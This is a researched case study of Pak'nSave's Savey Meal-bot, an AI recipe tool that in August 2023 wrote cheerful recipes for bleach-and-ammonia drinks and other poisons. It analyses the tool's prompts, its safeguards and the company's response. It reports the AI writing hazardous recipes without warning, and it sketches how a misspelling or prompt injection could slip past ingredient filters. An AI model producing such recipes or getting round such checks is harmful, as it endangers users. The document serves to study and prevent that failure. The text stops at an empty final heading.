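# Pak'nSave's Savey Meal-bot and its toxic gas recipe (New Zealand, 2023)

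## The recipe tool and its rules at launch, June and July 2023

Savey Meal-bot was a free web tool that generated recipes from leftover food. The New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave ran it from June 2023 to March 2025. In August 2023, people entered household poisons and got cheerfully worded recipes back, including one for a drink of water, bleach and ammonia. Bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas when mixed. No report of an injury has come to light. The case is still listed in catalogues of AI incidents largely because it is so simple. Pak'nSave connected a text box to a general-purpose AI model and asked customers to enter only food, and some ignored the request.

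### The companies and the pitch

Pak'nSave is a discount chain that opened its first store in Kaitāia in 1985, according to Campaign Brief's *PAK'nSAVE and TVNZ create media-first for 40th birthday* (2025). Supermarket News' *AI Versus The Consumer* describes its owner, Foodstuffs, as a New Zealand-owned grocery group whose other chains include New World and Four Square. The group includes a national company, Foodstuffs (N.Z.) Limited, and separate companies for the North and South Islands, all listed in PAK'nSAVE's *Privacy policy*. The recipe tool's terms list the national company as the operator, while the spokesperson who later answered reporters' questions worked for the North Island company. Most coverage calls them all "Foodstuffs".

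The company promoted the tool as a way to save money and waste less. Its launch release said that a New Zealand household throws out around NZ$1,500 of food a year, most of it forgotten at the back of the fridge. That number comes from a survey that the research firm Kantar ran for Rabobank, a bank, and KiwiHarvest, a food rescue charity. Kantar's *New Zealand Food Waste Survey* (2022) is based on 1,502 online interviews from April 2022, and its opening page gives the purpose as "nationally representative collateral for PR purposes". Households estimated the share of their weekly food that they wasted rather than weighing it, so the result depends on how well they remembered what they threw away. The average was 13.4%, which Rabobank's *Survey finds Kiwis throwing away more food* (2022) converted to $1,520 a year, implying a food bill of about $218 a week. The 2023 survey produced a similar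 figure of $1,510, according to Rabobank's *Less food being thrown away as Kiwis show greater commitment* (2025).

The recipes were written in the voice of Stickman, a stick figure who has fronted Pak'nSave's advertising since 2007. NZ Marketing's *Excellence in Long-Term Marketing Strategy winner 2025* (2025) calls him "the most affordable spokesperson" for a chain that promises the lowest food prices. The advertising agency FCB (now McCann New Zealand), which had worked for Foodstuffs since 1995, created him, according to NZ Marketing's *Best Long-term Agency Partnership 2021* (2021). FCB also shared the credit for the recipe tool. The trade site M+AD ran the agency's launch release as *PAK'nSAVE & FCB use Stick-tech to help NZ save money*, which quotes Jared Isle, creative director at the agency's FCB/SIX arm. Isle said there were already dozens of recipe finders, and the fun lay in generating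 an unlimited number of new recipes that could only come from Stickman, "unexpectedly hilarious and unexpectedly delicious". The agency had therefore intended from the beginning to make a tool that produced odd combinations and jokes.

### The launch date

PAK'nSAVE launched the tool publicly in the second week of June 2023. The company's announcement, *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), is dated Thursday 8 June, and M+AD's story also has a Thursday dateline. The marketing newsletter StopPress (2023) listed the launch in its 9 June bulletin. However, the NZ Herald reported a July launch in its story on the dangerous recipes.

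A change of name may explain the discrepancy. The tool was first called the Savey Mealmaker, at saveymealmaker.co.nz, and the original release, preserved on the news site Scoop as *Introducing The Savey Mealmaker*, uses that name throughout. Pak'nSave's own page has nearly the same text and the same June date but calls the tool "Meal-bot", so somebody must have edited it later. If the new name arrived in July, a reporter could easily have mistaken the renaming for the launch. This is a guess, since no announcement of the change has turned up. The June date is secure either way, because the company repeated it in a later release and the StopPress bulletin confirms it independently.

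### From ingredients to recipe

Visitors typed at least three ingredients into a free-text box, which accepted anything they entered instead of limiting them to a menu. The software then put those words into a prompt, the text sent to a language model. In a tool like this, the prompt combines the user's words with instructions the developer wrote in advance, presumably something like "write a funny recipe that uses these items". Foodstuffs' actual wording is not public.

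A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue or answer whatever text it receives. The Meal-bot used one to compose each recipe on the spot, whereas an ordinary recipe finder searches dishes that somebody wrote down and may have cooked, so a search for bleach finds nothing. Pak'nSave acknowledged in the tool's notice to users that nobody read the recipes before customers did.

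Some early output survives in an undated thread on the bargain-hunting forum Cheapies, *PAK'n SAVE Recipe Maker (using the ingredients you have at home)*, which links to the tool under its original name. The thread quotes the tool's introduction, in which Stickman calls it "my saviest stick-technology yet". Most of the recipes that people pasted below it have a title in capitals, a joke, a list of quantities and then the method. A fry-up of Brussels sprouts and anchovies, with cinnamon, Marmite and pickle, opens with a joke about why the anchovy crossed the road. Another person posted a prawn and bean curry with 21 ingredients, including coffee, apple and canned tuna, and wrote, "I cant believe this is serious lol".

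That curry illustrates the tool's habit of using every ingredient entered, however badly it fitted, which Gizmodo's *Supermarket AI Offers Recipe for Mom's Famous Mustard Gas* also describes. Sources disagree about whether the tool added ingredients the user hadn't entered. The NZ Herald and Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023) describe recipes built only from what the user entered. But the launch release promised "a few basic pantry staples" as well, and in Gizmodo's test the tool sometimes added bread or milk. The release and the test are better evidence than the Herald's and Newshub's one-line summaries.

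Customers could save a recipe and share it. If they didn't like the result, the tool would have another go.

### The model behind it

The model was very probably OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which also ran the regular version of ChatGPT at the time. The Decoder's *GPT grocery bot generating poison recipes is a prime example* identifies it as GPT-3.5 without qualification, as does TRT World's *New Zealand supermarket AI meal planner app suggests poisonous recipes*. SBS's *Supermarket chatbot raises eyebrows after generating toxic gas, poisonous jelly recipes* refers only to "the same technology behind ChatGPT".

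The trade press gives a different version number. Supermarket News names GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Pekic's *New Zealand Supermarket Rolls Out AI-Based Bot To Reduce Food Waste* names "ChatGPT-3", which was never a product name. Gizmodo's writer found it unclear which model the company was using.

None of the reporters explains how they knew which model the tool used, and the company's publicity mentions only "the magic of AI" at launch and "a generative artificial intelligence" later. Most likely, the trade papers shortened GPT-3.5 or confused two similar names, since people used "GPT-3" loosely for the whole family. But the identification rests on press reports, with no technical document from Foodstuffs or FCB to confirm it. The exact version matters mainly for comparisons with ChatGPT. If both products ran on the same model, a difference in how they handled a dangerous request must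 come from what each company built around it.

### The terms and the safeguards

Foodstuffs' Terms of Use for the tool are dated 6 June 2023, two days before the launch announcement and about two months before the poison recipes spread. Users had to be at least 18 and live in New Zealand. They were solely responsible for their input and agreed not to enter alcohol, illegal substances or "any non-food item".

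The last of these clauses shows that somebody at Foodstuffs, or a lawyer working for it, had thought before August about customers typing in things that nobody should eat. The clause is broad enough to cover a joke about cardboard, so whoever drafted it may not have been thinking of bleach in particular.

The ban on alcohol is odd for a leftovers tool, because a thrifty cook would want to use up the end of a bottle of wine. A user who had not read the terms closely could unintentionally break them while making a stew with it.

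A clause like this restrains only people who have read it and mean to comply. It lets the company say afterwards that a user broke the agreement, and perhaps helps it in a dispute. But if someone types "ammonia", the word goes into the prompt just as "carrots" would, unless software stops it. The rule that users must live in New Zealand is a harmless example. A writer for Gizmodo, an American site, entered radishes, Oreos, turbinado sugar and CBD, a cannabis compound, and received a "Radish Oreo CBD Salad". The page doesn't give the writer's location, but if it was the United States, the software didn't enforce the residence rule.

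In August, a Foodstuffs spokesperson told Newshub that the company had built safeguards into the tool during development, including "rules to prevent the use of items that aren't ingredients". The spokesperson said people also had to confirm that they were at least 18 and agree to use the tool for its intended purpose, producing recipes, before they could access it.

The meaning of "rules" is unclear. The word could refer to the clause in the terms, in which case the statement adds nothing, or to a line in the prompt telling the model to reject anything inedible. Such a line has some effect, but the user's words still reach the model, and the model may not follow the instruction. A filter in the code would be stronger because it could reject an entry before the model received it, but it would be only as reliable as its list of permitted foods or forbidden items.

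In the forum thread, the notes to the prawn curry end with the sentence "The ingredient list is valid." It looks like the model was instructed to check the ingredients first and included the result in the recipe by mistake. If so, Foodstuffs' rule was at least partly a line in the prompt. Another recipe in the thread, a baked dish of hot dogs, corn chips and ice cream, lists a non-food item among its ingredients, "Napkins, as desired". Either a user typed the word and no rule caught it, or the model added the napkins itself, which a filter on user input would not have prevented.

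Reports from August conflict on whether the tool restricted ingredients. Gizmodo reported that it had no restrictions, and gave cleaning products, glue and cat food as examples of what users could enter. When Newshub's staff tried it, the tool mostly failed to recognise the ingredients they entered, which suggests that some check was working by then. Newshub does not list what its staff typed, and Foodstuffs may have tightened the controls since launch, so the test is weak evidence about June. The software probably had some rule at launch, but one that let some unsuitable items through.

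### Early use

Early reactions to the tool seem to have been almost entirely good-humoured. Pak'nSave had asked staff at its Thames store to try it before the public did, and it publicised the leftover chicken fried rice and coconut banana bread pudding they made. This is the only trial that appears in the company's publicity, and the staff were using the tool as intended, to make meals.

A second press release, Foodstuffs South Island's *PAK'nSAVE Savey Meal-bot*, announced that more than 33,000 people had used the tool. Potatoes were by far the most popular ingredient, followed by carrots and cheese. Lauren Ness, Pak'nSave's senior marketing manager, called the tool "both popular and practical", and the release named a Smarties Surprise Tart as one of the tool's better ideas. Unlike the launch release, it stated at the bottom that Pak'nSave "makes no representations as to the accuracy of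 the recipe content". The version FMCG Business published as *Savey Meal-bot helps shoppers save money and slash food waste* also pointed readers to the terms of use.

The release is undated, but the best estimate is July or the first days of August. Ness refers in it to the launch "in June", which suggests that June was already over, and The Grocer's *How's this recipe for a refreshing drink?*, an article about the toxic recipes, quotes it. By 11 August, when Gizmodo updated its story, Foodstuffs was giving reporters a different count, of more than 35,000 recipes. If the two counts are close in time, there was about one recipe per person, so either most people tried the tool once and left, or the 33,000 included visitors who never made a recipe.

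## The toxic recipes and why the tool wrote them, August 2023

The first recipes to attract attention were unpleasant but edible, such as an "Oreo vegetable stir-fry". Liam Hehir, a New Zealand political commentator, saw people sharing results like these on social media and tried the tool with worse ingredients.

### Hehir's post and the copycat recipes

On 4 August 2023 Hehir entered water, bleach and ammonia into the meal-bot and posted the result on Twitter, recently renamed X. Edwards (2023), in the technology site Ars Technica, gives the date and wording of the post. The post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, puts it at about 7:26 that Friday evening in New Zealand.

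The tool had returned a recipe for a drink called "aromatic water mix", with a tagline that it would "quench your thirst and refresh your senses". The recipe included an invitation to enjoy the drink's "refreshing fragrance" but no warning. Water brought the entry up to the three-ingredient minimum and is probably also why the tool produced a drink.

Hehir told Newshub that the earlier recipes had "partly amused" him and that he wondered whether the tool had safety protocols or warnings. He thought it wouldn't be hard to build in a check for ingredients that people shouldn't mix. He also said "you'd have to be a real idiot" to follow the recipe. He was running an amateur safety test and already knew that the mixture was dangerous. He used no trick and only typed three words into the ingredients box, though The Decoder called it a "chatbot attack".

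Other people then entered poisons too, and shared recipes for a "poison bread sandwich", a "bleach-infused rice surprise", a bleach "fresh breath" mocktail and "methanol bliss", a kind of turpentine-flavoured French toast. Replies to Hehir's post included a "Thermite Salad" and a "Deliciously Deadly Delight", which combined ant poison, fly spray and bleach with Marmite. A "Mysterious Meat Stew" listed human flesh as an ingredient.

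The tone stayed cheerful throughout. "Ant Jelly Delight" came with a joke about why the ants joined the jelly, which Gizmodo judged lame. Some users also worded poisons to sound like food. The entry behind that recipe was "ant poison flavored jelly".

Several of these recipes gave some warning that they were dangerous. The Poison Bread Sandwich came with a suggestion to drink water to "dilute the toxic flavours", and other titles contained the word "deadly" or named the poison. "Aromatic water mix" was more worrying because it gave no such warning and many homes have both of its active ingredients under the sink.

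The recipes circulated as screenshots, which are easy to fake, and when Ars Technica tried to reproduce some of them on 10 August, it got an error message. But in its statements the company complained that people had misused the tool and did not dispute that the recipes were real, which is fairly good evidence that they were.

### The press coverage

In New Zealand, Newshub and the NZ Herald reported on Hehir's recipe. The Guardian then brought the story to readers abroad. FlowingData's *Supermarket provides AI-driven meal planner and is disappointed by the internet* (2023) credits the Guardian report to Tess McClure. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, has the report's full text under the title *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create chlorine gas* (2023). The American blog Boing Boing (2023) cited the report on 10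 August, six days after Hehir's post, so it was out by then.

Ars Technica followed on 11 August, and Gizmodo updated its story the same day with a comment from Foodstuffs. SBS covered the recipes in Australia. Other outlets mostly repeated The Guardian's account, as The Daily Beast did in *Supermarket’s AI Meal Planner Recommends Recipe for Chlorine Gas*. The Irish Examiner reprinted The Guardian's text as *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe*. Much of the foreign coverage is therefore based on one article, which drew on a handful of social media posts, so counting headlines exaggerates the amount of independent reporting.

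### Chloramines and the "chlorine gas" label

Many of those headlines wrongly called the gas chlorine. Mixing household bleach with ammonia produces toxic gases called chloramines, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners*. Chlorine gas comes from mixing bleach with an acid, such as vinegar or some toilet bowl cleaners, and Hehir had not entered an acid.

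The mistake seems to have started with Hehir. The published text of the recipe doesn't name a gas, but he posted that the tool "has suggested making deadly chlorine gas". The Guardian used "chlorine gas" in its headline and text, probably taking the term from his post, although a reporter could have made the same error independently. Boing Boing then added that chlorine had been a chemical weapon in the First World War. The Daily Beast, the Irish Examiner and The Decoder repeated the label.

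The AI Incident Database titled its entry "AI Meal Planner Suggests Hazardous Chlorine Gas Recipe". The Museum of Failure's later online exhibit, *AI Meal Planner*, also says that bleach and ammonia make chlorine gas.

Newshub, SBS and Edwards all wrote "chloramine" or "chloramines". Gizmodo corrected its text to match on 11 August, but its headline still refers to mustard gas, which is a different substance.

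The correction does not make the recipe much safer. The health department lists symptoms of chloramine exposure ranging from coughing, nausea and watery eyes to chest pain, pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. It lists the last two for chlorine as well. *Chlorine Gas Toxicity from Mixture of Bleach with Other Cleaning Products*, a 1991 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes how bleach and ammonia form monochloramine and dichloramine, which break down in water into hypochlorous acid and free ammonia gas. The ammonia irritates the airways and can itself cause pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. SBS added that high concentrations of chloramine gas can lead to coma and death. Because the gas is harmful to breathe, a person could be harmed while mixing the drink, before tasting it.

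The CDC report is also relevant to Hehir's remark about idiots. In 1990, American poison centres recorded 409 cases of chlorine exposure from mixing bleach with acids. Of these, 395 were unintentional, and most of the people exposed were adults. They were presumably cleaning, not making drinks, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people would follow a recipe containing bleach, but they do show that adults often combine the wrong products by accident. US regulators already expected consumer bleach and ammonia products above certain strengths to carry labels warning against mixing them, but the recipe included no such warning.

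### The same ingredients in ChatGPT

The Decoder asked ChatGPT for a recipe with water, bleach and ammonia, using GPT-3.5, the model that very probably ran Savey Meal-bot. ChatGPT blocked the request and cited a possible health hazard from toxic gases. The Grocer similarly reported that ChatGPT told "one user" that it "must advise against combining these substances". The Grocer did not name the version.

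Two informal tests prove little, because a language model chooses its words partly by chance and the same request can produce a warning on one try and a recipe on the next. If both tests had used an identical set-up that produced a warning only 22% of the time, two warnings in a row would still occur about once in every twenty pairs of tries. The tests therefore can't rule out a rate that low at the usual 95% confidence level.

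Hehir wanted to know whether the tool could write a dangerous recipe, and his single test is enough to show that it could, though not how often.

The Decoder's result shows that GPT-3.5, at least as OpenAI had set it up in ChatGPT, could connect these ingredients with toxic gas. This counts against Gizmodo's explanation that AI systems learn which ingredients often appear together but not what happens when they are combined. That limitation may well account for the bad cooking. But if both products used the same model, it is unlikely to be the main reason for the bleach drink, and the instructions and filters around the model are a likelier one. OpenAI may have used a differently trained version in ChatGPT, which would weaken the comparison.

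### Why the tool complied

Foodstuffs has published neither the prompt nor the code, so any explanation is an inference from the recipes.

The most likely explanation is the tool's prompt. When someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe with bleach and ammonia, the model can answer in any form, including a refusal. Savey Meal-bot probably put the same words into an instruction that called them ingredients and asked for a cheerful recipe. AI companies train these models to follow instructions, and the obvious way to follow that one is to write the recipe. If the prompt also required a title, a joke, a list of ingredients and a method, it left no natural place for a refusal.

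The surviving recipes share a fixed layout and use every ingredient entered, both of which are consistent with this account. A model instructed to use everything would include bleach just as it included radishes and Oreos.

The word "non-alcoholic" in the tagline of Hehir's recipe may have come from the prompt. The tool's terms banned alcohol, and if somebody had copied that ban into the prompt, the model could have been following it even though the drink contained bleach. This is a guess, and people describe plenty of ordinary drinks as non-alcoholic.

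The prompt explains why the model wrote such recipes, but for them to reach users, the checks around the model must also have failed or been missing. Any rules Foodstuffs had against non-food items did not stop "bleach" or "ammonia" on 4 August. A simple filter could have caught these common words in either the user's entry or the finished recipe. Many of the copycat recipes had the name of the poison in the title.

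An input check was also quick to add or tighten. On 10 August, Ars Technica received the error message "Invalid ingredients found, or ingredients too vague".

Chance may also have contributed. If the prompt did tell the model to reject inedible items, the instruction might have worked on most tries and failed on a few. People would then have posted the failures and ignored the refusals. For example, if the tool produced a poisonous recipe in 5% of attempts and 50 people each tried once, the probability of at least one such recipe would be 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. The Decoder warned that companies run new risks when they offer a system with random output to thousands or millions of users.

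Screenshots therefore can't show how often the tool complied. The Guardian and Edwards had between them named at least nine different recipes by 11 August, which suggests that it complied often. This evidence is weak because nobody published a count of failed attempts, but it makes bad luck alone an unlikely explanation. The prompt and the missing or ineffective check probably matter more.

### Who supplied the poison

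For every poisonous recipe described in the coverage, the user appears to have typed in the poison. The model wrote the title, the method and a recommendation to eat or drink the result. The ingredients it is known to have added were harmless, such as bread and milk.

A model can also introduce the poison itself. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Sam Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He then ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months and spent three weeks in hospital with hallucinations and paranoia. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against an upper reference limit of 7.3.

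The man who ate bromide had typed in nothing poisonous, so a filter on his question would not have helped. An input filter would have been enough to stop Savey Meal-bot from writing Hehir's recipe. The two failures also endanger different people, since Hehir knew what he was entering, while the man was following what he thought was health advice.

A customer who enters something harmful without realising it falls between these cases. Coverage of Savey Meal-bot contains no confirmed example, but a missing warning would do the most damage in this situation. Researchers have since tested models on questions of this kind.

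### Tests of newer models

A leading model in 2026 would probably warn a user about mixing bleach and ammonia, since GPT-3.5 could already do so in ChatGPT. This evidence is indirect, because the most closely related recent studies did not test a recipe tool with household chemicals as ingredients.

The newest of them, *Cooking Up Risks* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), covers people who openly intend harm. The researchers tested 12 models on 2,124 malicious questions about food, which GPT-5 had generated from American food-safety guidance. When asked directly, with no trick to get around their training, the models gave unsafe help in 11.62% of cases on average. The rate was 4.24% for Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and 35.64% for Mistral-Small-2603. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, had a rate of 18.31%, and its newer GPT-5.6-Luna had 4.47%.

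Another AI model scored the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. The bigger problem in applying them to Savey Meal-bot is that a malicious question gives the model a reason to refuse, while a bare list of ingredients contains no sign of intent. Luo and colleagues did not directly test for unsafe advice in reply to ordinary requests.

*SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025) tested something closer to an honest customer's mistake. It turned 104 established safety facts into 10,428 scenarios in which a user asks a question without noticing the hazard. In one, a parent is considering melon balls for a 10-month-old's lunch and asks what else to pack. A good answer warns that melon balls are a choking hazard before it suggests other foods. The best model tested, Claude-3.7-sonnet, passed the test for 58% of the facts. Much stronger models have come out since, but Chen and colleagues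 found only a weak correlation between a model's general capability and its score, so newer models may have improved less on this test than on other tasks.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, May 2026) used the same test questions and suggests why such warnings go missing. It builds on earlier evidence that models often have the relevant safety fact but fail to mention it. The researchers gave one copy of a model the fact in its instructions and told it to mention the fact when relevant. They then trained a second copy, which saw only the user's question, to answer as the first copy would.

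One of their examples closely resembles the Savey Meal-bot case. A user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old child. After a standard form of this training, a small Qwen model offered a "safe, simple, and delicious" recipe with the tomatoes halved or left whole. After the researchers' new form of training, it declined and explained that the child could choke. This is a single example from a model far weaker than today's best. Still, the training relies on a model's ability to answer the same question differently when its instructions mention the danger, which supports the view that Savey Meal-bot's prompt mattered.

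Models do better when the user asks about the danger directly. For *Investigating the Readability and Quality of AI Systems to Trending Questions*, Demirsoy and Dikici (2026) collected 15 of the most common web searches about food poisoning and had two experts rate ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's answers. ChatGPT scored 61 and 62 out of 80 on a quality scale, and DeepSeek scored 74 and 75. The scale measures clarity and balance, not medical accuracy, and the models were already old when the study appeared.

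Illingworth asked four chatbots the salt question in October 2026, and none repeated the bromide mistake. Illingworth wrote that the remaining problem was omissions in their answers.

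## Warnings, filters and retirement, August 2023 to March 2025

Foodstuffs kept Savey Meal-bot online while the poison recipes spread, and defended the tool to reporters. It removed the box where people typed their ingredients, probably within two weeks of Hehir's post.

### The company's statements

A spokesperson told The Guardian that the company was disappointed to see "a small minority" use the tool "inappropriately and not for its intended purpose". SBS repeated the comment. The spokesperson promised to "keep fine tuning our controls" and pointed out that the terms limited the tool to adults.

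The statement to Newshub was friendlier. The company wanted people "to have fun with the tool and be safe", and called AI "an ongoing learning process for us and the AI tech that powers the tool". The statement ended with the same promise about controls. Gizmodo also received the line about learning, so the company was probably sending reporters parts of one prepared text. It did not explain in any of the published quotations how bleach had got past its existing rules.

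The spokesperson also told Newshub that the tool had generated 35,000 meal ideas, "saving tonnes of leftover ingredients". The claim would hold if people cooked one recipe in ten and each meal used up 570 grams of leftovers, for a total of about two tonnes. But the company was counting the recipes generated, including any that contained bleach, and gave no sign of knowing how many people had cooked one.

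### The on-screen warning

In August, users saw a notice before they could use the tool. Edwards printed the fullest version. By continuing, users accepted the terms and confirmed that they were at least 18. Pak'nSave told them that a generative AI created the recipes, "which are not reviewed by a human being", and that they had to rely on their own judgement. It did not promise that the portions would be appropriate or that any recipe would be "suitable for consumption".

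The notice was accurate, but it did not mention household chemicals or fumes, so readers would more likely expect a bad meal than a toxic gas. It also appeared at the entrance to the tool, while people shared the recipes as text and screenshots. None of the early recipes that people pasted into the forum thread *PAK'n SAVE Recipe Maker (using the ingredients you have at home)* ends with a disclaimer, and the only warning in them is a joke about a "major food coma".

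Reports differ on when the notice first appeared. *AI recipe generator will leave you gassy*, an article on the technology news site TechHQ, described it as new. The technology site Next Nature listed it among the changes to the tool, and the AI news site DailyAI wrote that the supermarket had "appended" it. The Museum of Failure wrote that the company was "eventually forced to issue a stern warning".

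Most of the evidence is against them. The terms dated 6 June already contained the age limit. The Foodstuffs South Island release about 33,000 users, which probably came out before Hehir's post, has a disclaimer that begins with the same ten words as the on-screen notice's sentence about AI. The wording of at least part of the warning therefore probably predates the scandal. SBS and Gizmodo both described the notice without calling it new.

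The terms page and press release still don't prove that users saw the notice in June, because neither shows what was on the tool's opening screen. The launch release on Scoop also calls the tool "Savey Mealmaker", while the terms use its later name, so somebody may have edited the terms after 6 June without changing the date.

Some of the reports may have misread a description of the notice. TRT World called it "an attached caution", which a writer could easily take to mean that the company had just attached it. The wording most likely existed before August, and the company may have expanded it or made it more prominent afterwards. Nobody has published a dated picture of the June opening screen that would settle the question.

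### The error message

The tool accepted bleach and ammonia on 4 August, but by 10 August it was showing Edwards the "Invalid ingredients found" error.

TRT World got a longer version of the same message, which began in Stickman's voice: "My stick-tech didn't like that!" Its staff first entered ordinary pantry items and received a chicken pasta recipe. They then entered fabric conditioner, cookies and mint leaves together, and the tool refused. The fabric conditioner may not have caused the refusal, because the message also listed "too vague" ingredients as a possible reason, which might describe "cookies". Swapping the fabric conditioner for milk would have made a better test. Edwards's result is stronger evidence of a change because he was trying recipes that had worked for other people.

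Both outlets suggested that Pak'nSave had updated the tool after the publicity. That is likely, but the filter's start date is unknown, and a weaker version may have been running since June. The wording of the August error resembles the stray line about a "valid" ingredient list in the early prawn curry recipe. If the model had been judging ingredient lists from the start, the company may only have given it stricter instructions. The error's reference to vagueness fits this account, since a simple list of banned words can't detect a vague entry. But a programmer could also have written one catch-all message for every kind of failure.

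The filter may also have missed some invalid ingredients. In the reader thread for Boing Boing's *Supermarket chain's AI meal planner recommends recipes for “poison bread sandwiches”*, one person reported that the tool now stopped anyone who entered an invalid ingredient. Another soon replied, "Haha, not as fixed as they thought!" and linked to a post elsewhere on the forum. In the replies, people joked about soap and about measuring a gas by the cup, and one spelled the gas "Ethelyine", apparently meaning ethylene. If that spelling came from the recipe, the typing error may have helped the ingredient get past the filter, but the thread includes neither the recipe nor the date it was made.

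### The fixed ingredient list

Pak'nSave then stopped letting people type in ingredients. The Decoder found that shoppers had to choose from a predefined list, which did not include ammonia or human flesh. DailyAI found the same restriction and got a recipe for "Spring Onion Brisket Cupcake Juice Marmite Hot Sauce Surprise", which its writer thought didn't seem too bad. Next Nature reported only that users could suggest edible ingredients, which could describe either the list or the earlier filter.

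None of these articles dates the change. In the Boing Boing reader thread, comments about invalid ingredients come first, and two people further down complain that they can only select from a list. The forum closed the thread automatically after five days, so if it opened with the article on 10 August, the list had replaced typing by about 15 August.

The change may have come sooner. SBS reported on the afternoon of 11 August that the tool suggested "Favourites" such as chicken breast, yoghurt and cheese. These could have been part of the new menu, or suggestions beside the old text box.

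### How each safeguard handles the same ingredients

A blocklist rejects the items on a list and lets everything else through. An allowlist accepts only the items on its list. A model-based check uses a language model to classify each entry as food or not food before the tool generates a recipe. The table shows how basic versions of each would probably treat three entries: bleach, a misspelling of it, and the dried lavender flowers that appeared in one of the tool's early fritter recipes.

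| Entry | Blocklist | Model-based check | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| bleach | Rejects it, if somebody listed it | Very probably rejects it | Rejects it |
| bleech | Lets it through | Probably rejects it | Rejects it |
| dried lavender flowers | Lets them through | Probably lets them through | Rejects them, unless somebody listed them |

The misspelling "bleech" gets past a basic blocklist because the software compares letters, but the recipe model will probably still treat it as "bleach". A programmer can set the filter to catch near matches. A tolerance of one change would catch "bleech", but a tolerance of two would also reject "peach". Brand names and less familiar poisons would still get through until somebody added them to the list.

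A model-based check copes better with spelling variations and with products its developers never thought of. ChatGPT's refusal of Hehir's ingredients suggests that GPT-3.5 could have done this job at least some of the time. The Grocer similarly concluded that the technology "can sometimes check itself". But the answer can vary between attempts, and a user may be able to manipulate the model. Edwards mentioned prompt injection, entering text that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a weak check might accept "bleach, which the chef has already approved as a food".

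A menu removes that opportunity because users no longer enter any text. One Boing Boing reader wanted to try an erotica prompt and found only the menu. This was the most dependable fix available for stopping the particular recipes that had embarrassed Pak'nSave.

Customers could no longer ask about unlisted foods, a drawback for a tool meant to use up whatever was in the fridge, and staff had to add new foods themselves. The number of possible recipes stayed large. Even a hypothetical list of 100 items would allow 161,700 combinations of three and about 3.9 million of four.

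The list also controlled only what went into the model. A Boing Boing reader picked cheese, coffee and bacon and got a recipe for "Cheesy Bacon Coffee Bites". Its method uses a slice of bread that isn't in the ingredient list, so someone with a wheat allergy who checked only the ingredients would miss the bread.

A "Red Energy Dip" from the same thread, probably also made with the menu, combined Red Bull, baked beans, ice cream, prawns and eggs. The cook folds in beaten raw eggs, chills the dip for at least an hour and serves it. The method omits the prawns, so the cook has to guess whether to add them and whether to cook them first. Every ingredient is food, but raw egg can carry salmonella, and egg and shellfish are common allergens.

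Pak'nSave would have needed to check the finished recipes as well to catch problems like these. Software could have looked for raw egg or an unlisted allergen, though it would have missed some cases. Human review would have been expensive for a free tool, and customers would have had to wait for their recipes. At two minutes each, the first 35,000 recipes would have taken about 1,170 hours to review, or roughly three people working full time from launch until the middle of August.

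Other recipe generators had the same problem. OPB's *AI can generate recipes that can be deadly* (2024) describes DishGen, a tool launched in 2023 whose recipes read as if they came from a cookbook, with "wholesome" muffins and cheese sprinkled "generously". This polished style makes it harder to tell that a recipe is untested.

### The Christmas update and the usage figures

Pak'nSave kept promoting the tool. In December 2023 it announced in a release on Scoop, *Ham-azing! PAK'nSAVE's Savey Meal-bot Gets A Christmassy Update*, that it had added turkey, ham, brandy snaps and pavlova. This suggests that the fixed list was still in place, since a tool that accepted any word would not need new ingredients added.

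The company also recommended the tool as a way "to keep the kids entertained for free over the summer holidays". Kathrine Lynch, a food blogger working on the campaign, said children could learn to cook with it "under the supervision of a grown-up". The June terms required users to be at least 18, and in August the company had cited this limit as a safeguard. A child could help to cook within those terms if an adult operated the tool, but advertising it as children's entertainment fits poorly with an age limit. Supervision would also help with a raw-egg recipe only if the adult noticed the problem.

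According to the release, the tool had by then generated 92,978 recipes, about 58,000 more than in August. The bad publicity had evidently not put people off, and may have attracted some.

Growth then slowed sharply. Newshub's *How to save money and waste less food* (2024), which Pak'nSave paid for, gave a total of 96,803 recipes in February, only 3,825 more than in December. It also claimed that the tool "currently has 86,121 active users". That figure almost certainly counts everyone who had used the tool since launch, because it is far too high for a tool producing so few new recipes. The two totals give an average of 1.1 recipes per person. Sandy Botterill, a sustainability executive at Foodstuffs, said in the article that she used the tool three or four times a week, which would be far more often than the average user.

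### Retirement

On 28 March 2025 PAK'nSAVE added a short update above the original launch announcement. The company said Savey Meal-bot was "retiring" after 144,000 visits and "about 88,300 unique recipes", and directed readers to its food-waste tips. It gave no reason for the decision and did not link it to the events of August 2023. The update refers to "a year and a half" of service, although the tool had launched more than 21 months earlier. That may be loose rounding, or the tool may have stopped working before the announcement.

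The final recipe count is lower than the one from December 2023, but a running total can't fall. The most likely explanation is that the final count covered only "unique" recipes, a word the company had not used with the earlier figures. Customers who disliked a recipe could press refresh and get another from the same ingredients. The earlier totals may have included every attempt, while the last one counted each set of ingredients once. In that case, at least 8,500 of the 96,803 recipes reported by February 2024 were repeats. The company might instead have removed failed or offensive results, or taken the numbers from two different systems. It never defined either count, so it's impossible to tell from the final figure how much people used the tool in its last year.

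Visits are a better guide, if they are the same as the 113,158 "sessions" in the February article. If so, the tool received about 31,000 more visits over its last 13 months, or fewer than 80 a day.

In September 2026 Pak'nSave published its own recipe for imitation KFC, using AI to help set the quantities. Schulz (2026), in *Pak'nSave admits its AI-generated KFC recipe was wrong*, reported that it called for more than three tablespoons of salt and no flour. He cooked it, and everyone who tried it thought it was the saltiest thing they had ever tasted. Foodstuffs added a cup of flour on the day he asked about it. Every ingredient was ordinary food, so a fixed list like the Meal-bot's would not have blocked the recipe.

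## Misuse or design failure: how the case was classified, 2023 to 2026

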